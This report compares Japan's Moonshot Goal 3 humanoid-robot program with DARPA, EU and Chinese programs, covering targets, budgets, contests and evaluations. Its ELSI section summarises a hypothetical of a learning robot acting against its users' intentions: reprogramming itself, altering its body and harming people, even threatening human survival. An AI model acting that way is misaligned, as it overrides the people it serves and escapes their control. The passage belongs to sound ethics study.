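# Japan's Moonshot Goal 3 compared with American, European and Chinese state programs for AI robots

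## What Goal 3 is and how its targets changed in 2025

Moonshot Goal 3 is a Japanese government research program that aims to develop, by 2050, robots that learn and act by themselves and live alongside people. It is one of ten goals in the Moonshot Research and Development Program, which began research in 2020 and also covers quantum computers, fusion energy and typhoon control. For each goal, the government sets a long-term target and funds researchers to work backward from it. Goal 3 uses the term "AI robot" for a robot whose body and learning software are developed together. Since November 2025, the work has focused on humanoids, which are roughly human-shaped robots that can use places and tools made for people. The Japanese title uses the word *kyōsei* (coexistence), where the official English uses the phrase "act alongside human beings".

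Other governments support such machines in different ways. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, funds robotics programs and has run prize challenges, public contests that pay the teams whose machines best perform set tasks. The European Union funds robotics through its research programs and regulates AI under the heading of "trustworthy AI", which it defines as lawful, ethical and robust. China's government has drawn up plans for a humanoid robot industry.

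### Who decides and who pays

The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI), the government's senior science-policy body, sets the Moonshot goals. Under the rules in the Cabinet Office's *ムーンショット型研究開発制度ＣＳＴＩ５年目評価における付帯事項への対応について（目標１・２・３・６）* (2026), a program lasts at most ten years, and CSTI decides in the fifth year whether it continues or ends. Checkpoints called stage gates allow earlier changes of plan.

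The education ministry (MEXT) turns the goal into a research concept and funds it through the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), which signs the research contracts, manages the budgets and arranges outside reviews. Each goal has a program director, a senior researcher who chooses the projects with the help of outside experts. Project managers design and run one project each, but they can't start until the director approves the plan, according to JST's announcement of the latest selection (JST, 2026). The director keeps control over projects after they start. The current Goal 3 director, Kuniyoshi Yasuo, warned applicants in *Moonshot Goal3 PD's policy* that any project's plan and budget could change at a review in the first half of fiscal 2028, or sooner if the field changed.

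### The targets of 2020

MEXT's *R&D concept of “Realization of AI robots that autonomously learn”* (2020) argued that, because Japan's birthrate was falling and its population aging, robots would have to take on dangerous and understaffed work and support daily life, which would require them to learn on their own. In the proposed design, sensors in the robot's body supply data to the AI, which stores what it learns, makes a decision and sends motion commands back to the body. The ministry called the joint improvement of the AI and the body "co-evolution". It set three aims, each with one target for 2030 and another for 2050.

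| Aim | 2050 target (kept) | 2030 target (deleted November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Life companions | Robots that people feel comfortable with, physically at least a human's equal, that grow along with a person's life | Robots that over 90% of people feel comfortable with, under certain conditions |
| Robot scientists | A system that thinks and acts by itself in natural science and aims to discover principles and solutions | The same, for specific problems |
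| Places hard for people to work in | Robots that judge, act and grow by themselves there | Robots that operate by themselves in specific circumstances, under human supervision |

The Cabinet Office's website still carries this concept in English, so the deleted targets go on circulating.

### The first five years

Fukuda Toshio, a roboticist at Nagoya University, directed the first half. He began with four projects and added seven. Three of the eleven ended in fiscal 2023: one on living spaces for the Moon and Mars, one on robots that encourage people to change their behavior, and one on "biological cyborgs", which are living creatures fitted with tiny sensors and controllers.

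JST published the research money for each of the eleven projects in *令和7年度プログラム外部評価（中間評価）について（目標3）*, but gave no total. The amounts add up to 26.3 billion yen, including 1.9 billion for the three discontinued projects. The largest amount, 5.36 billion yen for Kunii Yasuharu's swarm robots for lunar caves, looks odd because that project began only in 2022 and the other lunar project of the same year received 2.18 billion. If that figure is a misprint, the total is too high.

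The most striking result came from Harada Kanako's project at the University of Tokyo, which uses AI to propose experiments and robots to carry them out. Fukuda (2025), in *目標3「2050年までに、AIとロボットの共進化により、自ら学習・行動し人と共生するロボットを実現」【CSTI 5年目評価】*, reported that the AI robot found 2 good materials in 7 tries, against 2 to 4 in 1,000 for scientists, and called this sixty times as efficient, though those figures imply roughly 70 to 140 times. Both multiples are very uncertain because the robot made only seven tries, which gives a 95% confidence interval for its true hit rate of about 4% to 71%. Even 4% would be about ten times the scientists' best rate, so the robot system probably did better, provided that the robot and the scientists chose from comparable candidates and meant the same thing by "good".

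Harada's team also reported that its AI robot found a culture medium that made plants grow 24% more than the one scientists had found. The robot also cut the time needed to inspect very small samples from 30 hours to one or two minutes. Ushiku Yoshitaka's project, also on automated science, ran a full cycle of hypothesis and experiment starting from 39 candidate molecules, and founded a company, NexaScience, to sell the AI.

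The robots for difficult environments were less autonomous than the aim implies. Yoshida Kazuya's modular machines, which changed shape to suit the job, could install solar panels on the Japanese space agency's mock lunar surface, but Fukuda conceded in April 2025 that the lunar robots did not yet work autonomously. In the disaster project, several construction robots moved soil together without a driver, but the team never built its planned small three-ton machine because the cost was too high. Researchers in the companion projects tested prototypes for care and housework. Fukuda told the Council that the program as a whole had produced 416 papers and 41 patents.

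### How the targets came to change

According to Fukuda, all three aims were on course for their 2025 milestones. At the April 2025 hearing, recorded in CSTI's *総合科学技術・イノベーション会議有識者議員懇談会［公開議題］議事概要* (2025), the JST official Nakajima agreed but said that the 2020 research plan and organization still needed a fundamental overhaul. The pressure for change came from outside the laboratories, as language models had transformed robot software and investors were putting enormous sums into humanoids. Suga, a member of the Council, doubted that Fukuda's teams were doing much together. He wanted results from joint work, not just from meetings, and thought new teams pairing hardware specialists with AI specialists were essential for the next phase.

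JST's outside evaluators reached a similar judgment in the autumn. They praised Fukuda's frequent site visits but saw a gap between his concept of co-evolution and the projects' actual work. Good results mostly stayed with the team that produced them, and integration was too weak even for a program in its fifth year. The overall grade, in JST's wording, was that the prospects for some milestones were uncertain.

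The evaluators rated most of the individual projects well but Goal 3 as a whole poorly. Kuniyoshi (2026), in *目標3「2050年までに、AIとロボットの共進化により、自ら学習・行動し人と共生するロボットを実現」*, reproduced the grades for the eight projects that had run to the end. All three companion projects and both lunar projects received an S, for results beyond expectation. Harada Kanako's science project received an A, while Ushiku's project and the disaster robot project each received a B, for plans or results that fell partly short. Given these grades, the later deletion of the lunar and disaster target can hardly have been a punishment for bad work.

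On 28 November 2025 the Council decided to continue Goal 3 with different targets. CSTI's *ムーンショット型研究開発制度５年目評価について（案）（目標３）* (2025), the draft submitted to that meeting, gives the reasons. The situation had changed greatly since 2020, because developers in the United States and China were connecting generative AI to humanoid bodies and already testing them on guard duty and stock-taking in factories and warehouses. The Council thought that Japan, which is strong in robot hardware, should concentrate on AI that works in the physical world. It wanted humanoids in particular because objects, tools and surroundings are designed for people.

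That last argument supports giving robots hands and a human reach more than it supports giving them legs. Kuniyoshi's call for projects did not exclude other body shapes, and his July 2026 plan includes both wheeled and two-legged platforms.

The Council left all three 2050 targets alone, deleted all three for 2030 and put two new ones in their place:

- By 2030, a prototype of a general-purpose autonomous humanoid that completes a series of tasks at a specific kind of site, with human help, while coping smoothly with changes, and that private investors might fund.
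- By 2030, the foundations of the components for a humanoid that can handle any situation.

The first target is more modest than "general-purpose" suggests. A robot with general-purpose autonomy could do almost anything a person can and take up new tasks without retraining for each, whereas the prototype has to manage particular tasks in a particular setting, with someone at hand to help. Investors will also have to judge whether it is fit for private investment, and the Council named no sum. Seeking such investment conflicts somewhat with the outside evaluators' earlier complaint that certain projects were chasing near-term business when a Moonshot program should look to 2050.

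The Council's vote confirmed new targets that were already in the ministry's draft of early September, MEXT's *「2050年までに、AIとロボットの共進化により、自ら学習･行動し人と共生するロボットを実現」研究開発構想案* (2025). JST had opened the call for new projects on 28 October, a month before the Council met, according to the timetable in JST's *目標3「2050年までに、AIとロボットの共進化により、自ら学習・行動し人と共生するロボットを実現」* (2026). The Council attached conditions, including benchmarks for comparison with work abroad, definite technical levels for the eighth and tenth years, and a handover to younger researchers. The Council's draft required an approved response by the end of the fiscal year in March 2026, but interviews with applicants ran until 23 March, and approval for Goal 3 came only on 14 July.

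### The second half under Kuniyoshi

Kuniyoshi, who heads an AI research center at the University of Tokyo, was due to take over on 1 December 2025. He set what he calls "True General-purpose Autonomy" as the objective for 2050. He thinks current humanoids need long training and tuning to master a task, and more of both when the task changes. He told applicants that he did not want proposals for such robots, or for robots that merely run fast or turn somersaults.

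His example of a suitable task for 2030 was helping someone get dressed. When asked aloud, the robot would fetch the clothes from a drawer, spread them out, undo the buttons, help the person into them and do the buttons up again. Applicants had to specify their chosen task, the conditions under which the robot would perform it (the kinds of clothes, the person's posture) and the disturbances it would have to handle, such as clothes missing from the drawer or a sleeve turned inside out.

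JST received 53 applications and chose 14. It chose 3 of the 11 applications for integrated projects, which must develop both a complete robot and the intelligence to finish a series of tasks. It also chose 4 of the 23 for specialized projects, which may develop only one of the two, and 7 of the 19 for elemental projects, which are small studies of unproven ideas. More than half of the new managers are in their forties or younger.

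Ogata Tetsuya of Waseda University leads the only integrated project that clearly continues an earlier one, on a care robot. Kawaharazuka Kento of the University of Tokyo wants humanoids that people can teach by hand, by example or in words, and that pass their skills on to other robots. His tests for 2030 include a house move with unfamiliar objects. Harada Kensuke of the University of Osaka is building a humanoid for construction sites that by 2030 should attach loads to cranes and do inspections every day without an operator. Among the specialized projects, Sakaino Sho of the University of Tsukuba has promised at least ten kinds of non-routine work in places such as food factories and farms, with each new job set up the same day from a few demonstrations. None of the fourteen projects has scientific discovery or the Moon as its main subject. The 2050 target for robot scientists therefore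 remains without a dedicated project, although the Council hoped that researchers would keep exploring such uses.

Kuniyoshi has also set levels that the program as a whole must reach. In 2028 his teams must show a robot completing, despite some disturbance, at least one kind of task that earlier robots could not do. In 2030 a prototype must finish a series of tasks in at least two kinds of real workplace jobs, with human support, even when items are missing or someone has moved them. The teams must also lay the groundwork for two theories, one of how robots generalize from little data and one of how robots and people can cooperate safely.

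Kuniyoshi has not specified a success rate, a number of trials or a minimum size of disturbance for these levels, so a single well-prepared demonstration might pass. He intends to compare the robots with foreign ones every year on two abilities, adapting to a changing situation and exploring unknown objects by force and touch. These comparisons could make the assessment somewhat more rigorous if the teams publish failures as well as successes.

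The call also capped direct costs at 3 billion yen for each of three integrated projects, 1 billion for each of four specialized ones and 100 million for each of seven elemental ones, for a total of 13.7 billion yen. Actual spending may be lower, since Kuniyoshi told applicants not to inflate their plans to reach the caps, and he settles each budget with the project's manager after selection. The total is about half of what the program's first half cost, though the comparison is rough because direct costs exclude overheads and the earlier figures may include them. It is also far below the 387.3 billion yen that the economy ministry has for fiscal 2026 alone for AI models meant for robots and other physical uses, according to the Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*.

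Goal 3 may receive more money. In July 2026 Kuniyoshi asked for extra funds, if the government could find them, to build more prototypes, bring in more AI researchers and add themes such as robots that can decide for themselves when communications fail. Nine days later the Cabinet Office listed much the same uses for "the additional budget" but gave no amount. In August the ministry requested 57.7 billion yen for its whole Moonshot program in fiscal 2027, with AI robots among three areas to strengthen (MEXT, *令和９年度概算要求のポイント*, 2026). The corresponding figure for fiscal 2026 was 1.6 billion yen. Comparing the two overstates the increase, because Goal 3 alone used about 5 billion yen a year in its first half and most of the money must have come from elsewhere. Goal 3 has received none of the 57.7 billion yen, which would cover several goals in a fiscal year that starts in April 2027.

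## What the American, European and Chinese programs set out to build, and at what scale

Under Goal 3, each team proposes the task that its robot will attempt in 2030. In a DARPA prize challenge, the agency picks the tasks, and every team attempts the same ones over the same few days. DARPA works for US national security, and its program managers define their own programs, according to its website, whereas the Goal 3 director works toward a goal that the government has set. DARPA's deadlines are also much closer. The DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster robots, took less than three years from kickoff to finals, while Goal 3 has a thirty-year timeline.

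### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

The contest grew out of the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011. *DARPA Robotics Challenge* (2014), by program manager Pratt, quotes an analysis of the first 24 hours that found several moments when minor differences would have kept events from getting out of control. It also lists disaster relief among the US Defense Department's ten primary missions, which helps explain why a military agency paid for the contest. First-response experts told DARPA that a robot would need to get through doors, climb steep stairs, cross rough ground and use whatever tools were at hand. According to Robohub's *DARPA’s Robotics Challenge* (2015), the agency concluded that only a humanoid could do all of this. Japan's Council gave much the same reason for choosing humanoids ten years later.

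DARPA combined grants with prizes. *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC)* (Pippine, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) puts the first grants at about $1.8 million for each of seven teams building complete robots and up to $375,000 for each of eleven teams writing software. Another 115 software teams funded themselves. After a simulated round in June 2013, seven teams received more money and an Atlas, a humanoid robot made by Boston Dynamics. Physical trials that December helped DARPA decide which teams to keep supporting, and eleven teams then received up to $1.5 million each. Schaft, a Japanese startup, won the trials by a wide margin, but Google bought it and it withdrew before the finals.

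Twenty-three teams, eleven of them from outside the United States, competed in the finals in California on 5 and 6 June 2015. Each robot had an hour to drive a vehicle, climb out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. The surprise task involved a plug or a switch, according to the organizers' official account (Krotkov, Hackett and colleagues, 2017). The robots carried their own power and had no safety ropes, and DARPA disrupted the link to their operators because poor communications had hampered the robots sent into Fukushima. DARPA also withheld blueprints of the door handle and the valve so that teams could not script the robots' movements in advance.

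According to Pellerin (2015), in *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals*, each team had two runs and kept the better one, with ties broken by time. Three robots scored the full eight points. The fastest, DRC-Hubo from the South Korean institute KAIST, took 44 minutes and 28 seconds, as Science News' *Humanoid robot tops other bots in defense agency’s challenge* reported, and won $2 million. The next two teams won $1 million and $500,000. According to a later Robohub article, 19 teams scored at least one point, and 10 got more than half of the points.

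The winning robot's success only partly supported the case for the human form. Its designer, Jun Ho Oh, told IEEE Spectrum that two-legged walking was still unstable and that a single error could be catastrophic. He therefore put wheels on the robot's knees so that it could kneel and roll wherever it did not have to walk.

Other robots fell often, and NPR (2015) reported dozens of falls in two days. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, draws on voluntary reports from the teams and on videos. Most humanoids fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got up again. All of the top six teams made serious operator errors that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task, so the contest tested operators as well as robots. Small differences also caused trouble. KAIST had problems with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practiced with,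 and a Japanese team's robot fell because its estimate of the ground's height was off by four centimeters.

Atkeson and colleagues concluded that only two of the teams that attempted every task would have been useful in a real disaster. Both teams had ties to Carnegie Mellon University, where several of the researchers worked, and one was the researchers' own. But the researchers thought none of the robots in the contest could have coped with Fukushima.

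The only total cost found for this report is Robohub's figure of $96.6 million over three years, published days before the finals. The grants and prizes that Pippine and colleagues list add up to about $49 million at most. If both figures are right, roughly half of the money went to other things, presumably including the Atlas robots, the simulation software and the events. The prizes came to $3.5 million, an amount that also appears in the payment records of Washington Headquarters Services, a Pentagon administrative office.

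For that money DARPA got a public comparison in which teams could not hide their failures. Goal 3's tests for 2028 and 2030 won't expose failures in the same way, because the teams choose the tasks and can rehearse them. But Pippine and colleagues warned that contest organizers feel tempted to adjust the difficulty so that more teams finish, which can change the resulting technology. DARPA's format also suits tasks that a judge can score in an hour, such as turning a valve, and would be much harder to use for testing whether an elderly person is content to have a robot around for years.

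DARPA used the format again in the Subterranean Challenge, which ran from 2018 to 2021. Robots explored tunnels, city underground spaces and caves, and teams earned points for correctly identifying objects hidden there. In the final, in a Kentucky cavern, two teams tied on 23 points, and one of them, CERBERUS, took the $2 million first prize. The results published by DARPA (2021) also suggest that grants mattered for physical robots. The six teams with DARPA funding took the top six places in the physical contest, and the two self-funded teams scored 2 points each. Self-funded teams took all three prizes in the parallel simulation contest. Two contests are thin evidence, but the pattern makes sense because good robots are expensive to build and repair, while a small group with no grant can write good software.

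### What DARPA funds now

DARPA's recent robotics work is closer to battlefield use. Its program for self-driving off-road vehicles was nearing its end in January 2026, after years of testing with the Army and the Marine Corps, according to DARPA's *RACER’s finish line* (2026). In a demonstration three months earlier, Army engineers used one of the program's heavy vehicles to practice breaching obstacles.

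Two contests concern medicine. In the Triage Challenge, teams find and assess casualties, and a University of Maryland team won $1.5 million using drones and four-legged Spot robots (Violante, 2026, *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*). The other contest offers $3.5 million for robots that assist trauma surgeons and eventually operate alone (DARPA, *Surgical*). Among other abilities, it rewards learning a new task quickly from a few examples, which several Goal 3 teams have also promised.

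In its newest plans, DARPA has moved away from humanoids. At the 2015 finals of its Robotics Challenge, its director, Arati Prabhakar, looked forward to robots that would "work alongside people" in disasters. DARPA's *Rethinking robotics with physical intelligence* (April 2026) described that as a job for commercial robotics. DARPA argued that defense needs machines for hostile places with poor communications and little chance of human help, and that these machines might be smaller, larger, softer or stranger than a person. It asked researchers for materials that can sense, compute and move without sending data to a central processor. This was a request for ideas, followed by a workshop, and is not yet a funded program.

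A second request is for AI that lets robots form teams by themselves, to address a shortage of people. Defense One's *Pentagon seeks smarter, self-organizing drones as autonomous-warfare budget is poised to skyrocket* (2026) cites an estimate by the retired general David Petraeus and the scholar Isaac Flanagan that keeping one Predator drone patrol in the air continuously took nearly 150 people. The Pentagon wants a few operators to direct many machines, whereas Goal 3's companion projects begin with one robot that gets to know one person.

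American military interest in humanoids continues outside DARPA. The Army held a contest for commercial models, and *美國陸軍機器人競賽評選贏家 推進人形科技軍事探索* (SUN MEDIA, 2026) reported 103 proposals and five winners. Nine finalists demonstrated their technology at a Marine Corps base in September 2026. The organizers' next concern is power supply, which was already a concern at DARPA's 2015 finals.

### Europe's partnership and China's industrial plan

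The European Union has no single counterpart to Goal 3 and funds robotics mainly through Horizon Europe, its research program for 2021 to 2027. The European Commission publishes work programs that describe the results it wants, and groups of universities, institutes and companies, usually from several countries, compete for grants. Outside experts score the proposals on scientific excellence, likely impact and quality of planning. Each project's success is therefore judged against its own plan, and there is no common test of the finished robots.

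The AI, Data and Robotics Partnership, agreed in 2021, gives industry and researchers a say in the content of the work programs. The Commission committed up to 1.3 billion euros by 2030, and the private partners promised to match it. euROBIN, a Horizon Europe project led by the German Aerospace Center, links robotics laboratories. It holds contests in which rival teams also share software, a direct remedy for the kind of weak integration that JST's evaluators criticized in Goal 3.

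China's plan aims more to build an industry than to produce a research result. In November 2023 its industry ministry published guiding opinions that set targets for humanoid robots. By 2025 China was to have an early innovation system, with breakthroughs in the robot's "brain" (its AI models), "cerebellum" (its control of movement) and limbs. Companies were to be making humanoids in batches, two or three of them with global influence. By 2027 the ministry wanted a secure supply chain and humanoids deeply integrated into the real economy.

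In March 2025 China's state planning agency announced a venture capital fund that was supposed to attract nearly a trillion yuan for advanced technologies over twenty years. In October the Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026 to 2030 five-year plan named embodied AI, meaning AI that perceives and acts through a physical body, as an industry of the future. By November the planning agency had counted more than 150 humanoid robot makers, over half of them startups or newcomers from other industries, and was warning against a flood of near-identical products.

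### What the shipments show

Shipment figures give some idea of how far the machines have got. In his July 2026 plan, Kuniyoshi cited a Chinese report whose title puts worldwide humanoid shipments in 2025 at nearly 18,000. He gave a breakdown for part of the total:

| Use | Humanoids shipped in 2025 | Share of 18,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 6,624 | 36.8% |
| Reception and guiding | 1,962 | 10.9% |
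| Manufacturing | 1,656 | 9.2% |

These numbers are approximate. Each is exactly a round percentage of 18,000, so they probably come from multiplying estimated shares by a rounded total. The three uses also leave about 7,800 robots unaccounted for. Still, there are four times as many robots in entertainment as in manufacturing, and only a large error would reverse that order.

If the figures are roughly right, China's 2025 target of batch production looks plausible, since Kuniyoshi describes Chinese companies as already set up to mass-produce cheap full-size models. The 2027 target looks much harder, because a robot that dances at an event counts as a shipment but does little for the real economy. The planning agency's warning suggests that Chinese officials see the problem too.

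In the same breakdown, Kuniyoshi could not confirm a single humanoid made or shipped in 2025 for homes, medical care and welfare, farming, construction or disaster sites, which are most of the places where his Goal 3 teams want to work. He sees the gap as an opportunity and presents a forecast in which the humanoid market grows from about $1.5 billion in 2025 to about $8.8 trillion in 2050, with homes as the largest part. But the forecast assumes growth of 41.5% every year for 25 years, so it is very weak evidence of future demand for humanoids at home. The lack of shipments might equally mean that the work is too difficult or that customers aren't interested.

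### How the sums compare

No two of the published budgets cover the same thing.

| Program or body | Amount | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 3, second half | At most 13.7 billion yen | Direct costs of fourteen projects, over three to five years |
| DARPA Robotics Challenge | $96.6 million | One program over three years, according to Robohub |
| DARPA as a whole | $4.322 billion for fiscal 2026; $5.039 billion requested for 2027 | All of the agency's work, most of it unrelated to robots |
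| AI, Data and Robotics Partnership | Up to 1.3 billion euros of EU money, and as much again from the private side | AI and data as well as robotics, up to 2030 |
| China's venture capital fund | Nearly 1 trillion yuan | A target for investment in many technologies over twenty years, much of it from local governments and private investors |

The first two rows are the closest match. At 150 yen to the dollar, the ceiling for Goal 3's second half is about $91 million, slightly less than DARPA spent on the Robotics Challenge over a shorter period and at 2015 prices. Goal 3 is therefore an ordinary size for a single government robotics program. It looks small mainly beside figures that cover whole agencies or industries. The Chinese sum, in particular, is money that officials hope investors will put into companies, expecting shares and profits in return.

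The largest American figure is for drone warfare, not research on robots that learn. Defense One reported that the budget of the Pentagon's lead office for drone warfare, which is separate from DARPA, would rise from $226 million to $54 billion under the proposal for fiscal 2027.

Goal 3's leaders worried most about the comparison with private spending. In April 2025 Fukuda put investment by the leading companies in the United States, Europe and China at several hundred billion yen, while Goal 3's entire first half cost 26.3 billion yen. A public program of this size cannot win by doing the same work as those companies, and each of its plans has tried to explain what it would do differently.

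### How Goal 3's leaders have placed it

In 2020 Japan's education ministry, MEXT, was fairly confident about the country's position. It rated the United States strong in both basic and applied research and credited large investments by industry, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of civilian basic science. It considered Europe good at basic research but weak at applying it, because Europe had no giant IT companies. China, in its view, was growing remarkably fast but seemed to be behind in AI innovation. Japan ranked third in both patents and papers that combined AI with robots, and the ministry believed that Japan's skill in fine-tuning components to work together made the country overwhelmingly competitive in industrial robots. The patent and paper searches dated from 2018, and the judgment on China has since become especially outdated.

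By April 2025 Fukuda was defending a narrower position. He argued that robots elsewhere had mostly replaced people in simple work, while Goal 3 had aimed at contact with people, at understanding them, and at jobs and places beyond human reach. But he also drew arrows to show foreign companies moving toward the areas Goal 3 had aimed at. He recommended concentrating on three things he thought still got little attention abroad: movements that involve touching a person, adapting to that person's tastes, and fine handwork.

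Kuniyoshi's July 2026 version is about how robots learn. He calls the American and Chinese approach "top-down" because developers use huge amounts of data to build general abilities into the robot beforehand. American companies mostly generate the data in simulation, while Chinese companies collect it by having people operate real robots remotely. He tentatively suggests that Goal 3 should take a "bottom-up" approach, which could set the program apart. In this approach, the robot learns on site from a little data, through trial and error and touch.

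The contrast fits the companies better than the governments. DARPA's 2026 request for materials with built-in sensing and computing emphasizes the body as much as anything in Goal 3 does, and its surgery contest rewards learning from few examples. The European partnership funds AI, data and robotics together without committing to either method. China's 2023 plan gives an important place to large AI models, but also to limbs and components, and Kuniyoshi himself notes that Chinese developers are working on touch sensors and force control.

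Goal 3 is only partly bottom-up. Sakaino's project uses a vision-language-action model, a large model that turns images and instructions into movements, and adds fine control of force at a lower level. Ogata's care robot will also use foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data for many uses. Outside Goal 3, Japan's economy ministry has a much larger budget for AI models than Goal 3 does, so Japan is in effect funding both approaches.

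It may still be a sensible one. The longer drill bit that troubled KAIST in 2015 is the kind of small surprise that on-site learning should handle. The American and Chinese companies are spending heavily on the assumption that training on far more data will let robots cope with such surprises equally well, but that remains an open question. Kuniyoshi's planned yearly comparisons could provide evidence, particularly if his teams test the best foreign robots on tasks that neither side has rehearsed.

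## Coexistence as Goal 3's idea of a safe robot

A robot that learns on the job by trial and error will make some of its errors next to people. Goal 3 addresses this problem mainly through the idea of coexistence. In July 2026 Kuniyoshi listed five abilities that a single robot would need to support people throughout society: adapting to human surroundings, understanding people, being safe to touch, working as well as a person does and learning on the spot. He also wants it to be sensitive to people's values and feelings.

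The 2050 target adds a lifelong relationship. JST's *Goal 3*, an illustrated guide to that future, describes a society in which everyone has a partner robot, much as everyone has a smartphone today. The robot grows up with its owner, watching over the child and later helping with work, housework and nursing care. Fukuda, the former director, hoped for *aun no kokyū*, the wordless coordination of two people who know each other well. His proposals for the second half included robots that can judge right and wrong. At the April 2025 hearing, he conceded that engineers had more or less achieved all the powers of the cartoon robot Astro Boy except this one.

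### How to measure comfort

The 2020 comfort target used the Japanese phrase *iwakan o motanai*, which means not having a sense that something is out of place (*iwakan*). Over 90% of people were to meet this condition when they did things together with the robot under certain rules. The official English is "feel comfortable with", which also appears in JST's *Moonshot Goal 3*. That is a stronger condition, since someone may notice nothing odd about a robot in a shop and still not want it to wash them.

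In a supplement to MEXT's 2020 concept, Fukuda gave the example of a shop robot that serves customers, reads their gestures and expressions, and talks and moves without causing *iwakan*. Neither he nor the ministry specified who the people would be, how long they would spend with the robot, or which answers would count.

It seems that nobody settled on a measure before the Council deleted the target. The milestone for 2025 left out the percentage. Fukuda told the Council only that he had worked backward from 2050 to a 90% target for certain rules and settings. In its November 2025 evaluation, the Council found steady progress toward robots that cause no *iwakan*. It cited prototypes that teams had demonstrated under particular conditions, but gave no count of people who felt at ease.

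A test would not have been especially hard to design. If 29 randomly chosen people had all reported no *iwakan*, that would have shown with 95% confidence that more than 90% of the population they were drawn from felt none. Choosing the people would have been harder, because a care home's residents, staff and visitors may feel very differently about the same machine.

The new 2030 target keeps the phrase but applies it to how the robot performs its tasks. The prototype must respond to changing conditions "without *iwakan* in practical use" while it completes them. Hayashibe Mitsuhiro of Tohoku University has adopted the same wording for a farm humanoid that will harvest crops and strip leaves. Because this robot will handle plants, which cannot feel unease, the phrase presumably means that it works smoothly enough for the farmer. Smooth operation is easier to engineer than comfort, but a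 team could now meet the 2030 target without asking people how they felt about the robot.

### The care robot AIREC

The program's most direct attempt at coexistence is AIREC (AI-driven Robot for Embrace and Care). In the first half, Sugano Shigeki's team at Waseda University used it to help a person sit up in bed. As it worked, the robot estimated changes in the person's condition and adjusted its movements and conversation to suit. Fukuda also reported that robots in the companion projects had helped people move into wheelchairs and put on socks.

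The Waseda team used deep predictive learning, in which a robot keeps predicting what its sensors will register next and uses those predictions to adjust its movements. Fukuda told the Council that the method needed a hundredth or a thousandth of the usual data and worked in real time. Speed matters a great deal when a robot is holding a person, who may cough or pull away.

The program's reports on these demonstrations omit most of the data a reader would want from a trial. JST's outside evaluators credited AIREC with a high success rate after little training, but gave no rate, number of attempts or number of participants. They also wrote that many patients with Parkinson's disease or a movement disorder that affects writing improved to some extent in Shimoda Shingo's companion project, but reported neither a count nor a comparison group. Fukuda acknowledged that the companion robots were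 not yet small or light enough for practical use.

Ogata Tetsuya, who now leads the AIREC project, has promised that the robot will change diapers by 2030. The task is a good choice because it combines turning, wiping, undressing and dressing a person, and because care workers badly want help with it. It also tests both comfort and physical safety, since the person may be embarrassed or confused and old skin tears easily.

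Suzuki, a Council member, questioned whether a single machine needed to do everything. Suzuki argued that an aging society needs a robot that can talk and a robot that can help with toileting, and that separate machines would be closer to a viable industry. Fukuda replied that Goal 3 already had a robot that took people to the toilet and pulled their pants down and up. That example rather supports Suzuki's argument, since the robot is a special-purpose machine.

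### Hands, skin and signs of discomfort

Tadakuma Kenjiro of the University of Osaka is designing robot hands and arms that should stay fairly harmless when the software goes wrong. Robots usually rely on sensors to detect danger and a stop function to halt the motors, but Tadakuma wants to build the protection into the mechanism. The hands have fewer motors than joints, and mechanical links make several joints move together, so a faulty command is less likely to produce a dangerous force. The mechanism yields to sideways forces but holds firm against gravity, so it can keep supporting a load. He has until 2028 to show that the principle works in hardware.

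Of all the new projects, this one comes closest to safety in the ordinary engineering sense, because its protection does not depend on anyone's feelings or on the robot having learned correctly. It makes dangerous forces less likely but does not rule them out. It also covers only the hands and arms, and a humanoid strong enough to lift an adult could injure someone by falling on them.

Two other teams are working on contact with the rest of the body. Iida Fumiya of the University of Tokyo plans to cover a humanoid in soft touch sensors by 2028. Kawahara Yoshinobu of the University of Osaka is developing movements that stay stable after an unexpected bump and recover from failure. He will first evaluate them in simulation and on a robot arm.

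Yoshimura Natsue of the Institute of Science Tokyo is looking for bodily signs of discomfort. When one person helps another to move, the helper can often sense how much force and speed the other finds comfortable. Yoshimura will record several kinds of biological signals from humans and monkeys to find out what changes when this happens. She hopes to give robots a simpler version of the same ability, and aims to have a way to detect a comfortable level of force by 2028. It is still a hypothesis that such signals exist in a form a robot could use.

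Nakagawa Chihiro of Osaka Metropolitan University is studying people who only pass a robot in the street. Her humanoid will have wheels on its feet, and by 2028 she intends to use virtual reality to find out how it should move so that people are less likely to find it frightening or in the way. Virtual reality is a sensible way to test alarming movements because nobody can be hurt, but for the same reason it can't establish how people will behave around a heavy machine that could hit them.

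### What the ethics group covered

Goal 3 handles wider questions under the heading of ELSI, for ethical, legal and social issues. The program recruited four outside experts for a study group led by the sociologist Tomoeda Toshio. The group met each of the eight projects twice and wrote an internal report. JST published an updated version, *目標３ ELSI 論点整理* (2025), at the end of the program's first half. The group aimed to identify issues rather than write detailed guidelines, so the report places no requirements on the new projects.

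Much of the group's discussion was about liability. The group observed that people interpret rules loosely, but a self-driving car that obeys the speed limit when everyone else is speeding may cause jams or collisions. Lawmakers could let robots bend rules as people do, which would make the robots harder to predict. They could rewrite the law in much finer detail, which would take enormous effort. Or they could write separate rules for robots and require people to make allowances for them.

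The group considered a learning robot that acts against its users' intentions. It thought that a robot's standards might change, or that it might reprogram itself and alter its own body, and then harm someone while pursuing a goal a person had given it. In the group's view, the debate would ultimately be about how to limit the robot's freedom. The group doubted that robots would ever set their own goals, but accepted that if they did, they might threaten human survival. As long as people set the goal and the limits, it held those people responsible. This helps to decide whom to blame, but the group proposed no way to test for behavior that goes against users' intentions, or to interrupt it.

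The group gave less attention to misuse. It recognized that others would use the technology for purposes its inventors had not intended. It called for minimizing abuse and for discussion during the technology's development, but suggested no specific measures.

The group's report has a chapter on personal data but no section on hacking. In April 2025, the director of Goal 1, a sister program on remotely controlled avatars, told the Council that the program had set up one team to break its authentication and another to defend it. Hacking is also a concern for Goal 3 because Kuniyoshi has suggested operating its humanoids remotely through Goal 1's platform, where an intruder might gain control of a machine strong enough to lift a person. The Council had asked for a joint plan with Goal 1 that covered ethical issues as well as standards. Kuniyoshi replied in July 2026, mentioning remote control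 and further talks on standards but nothing specific about ethics.

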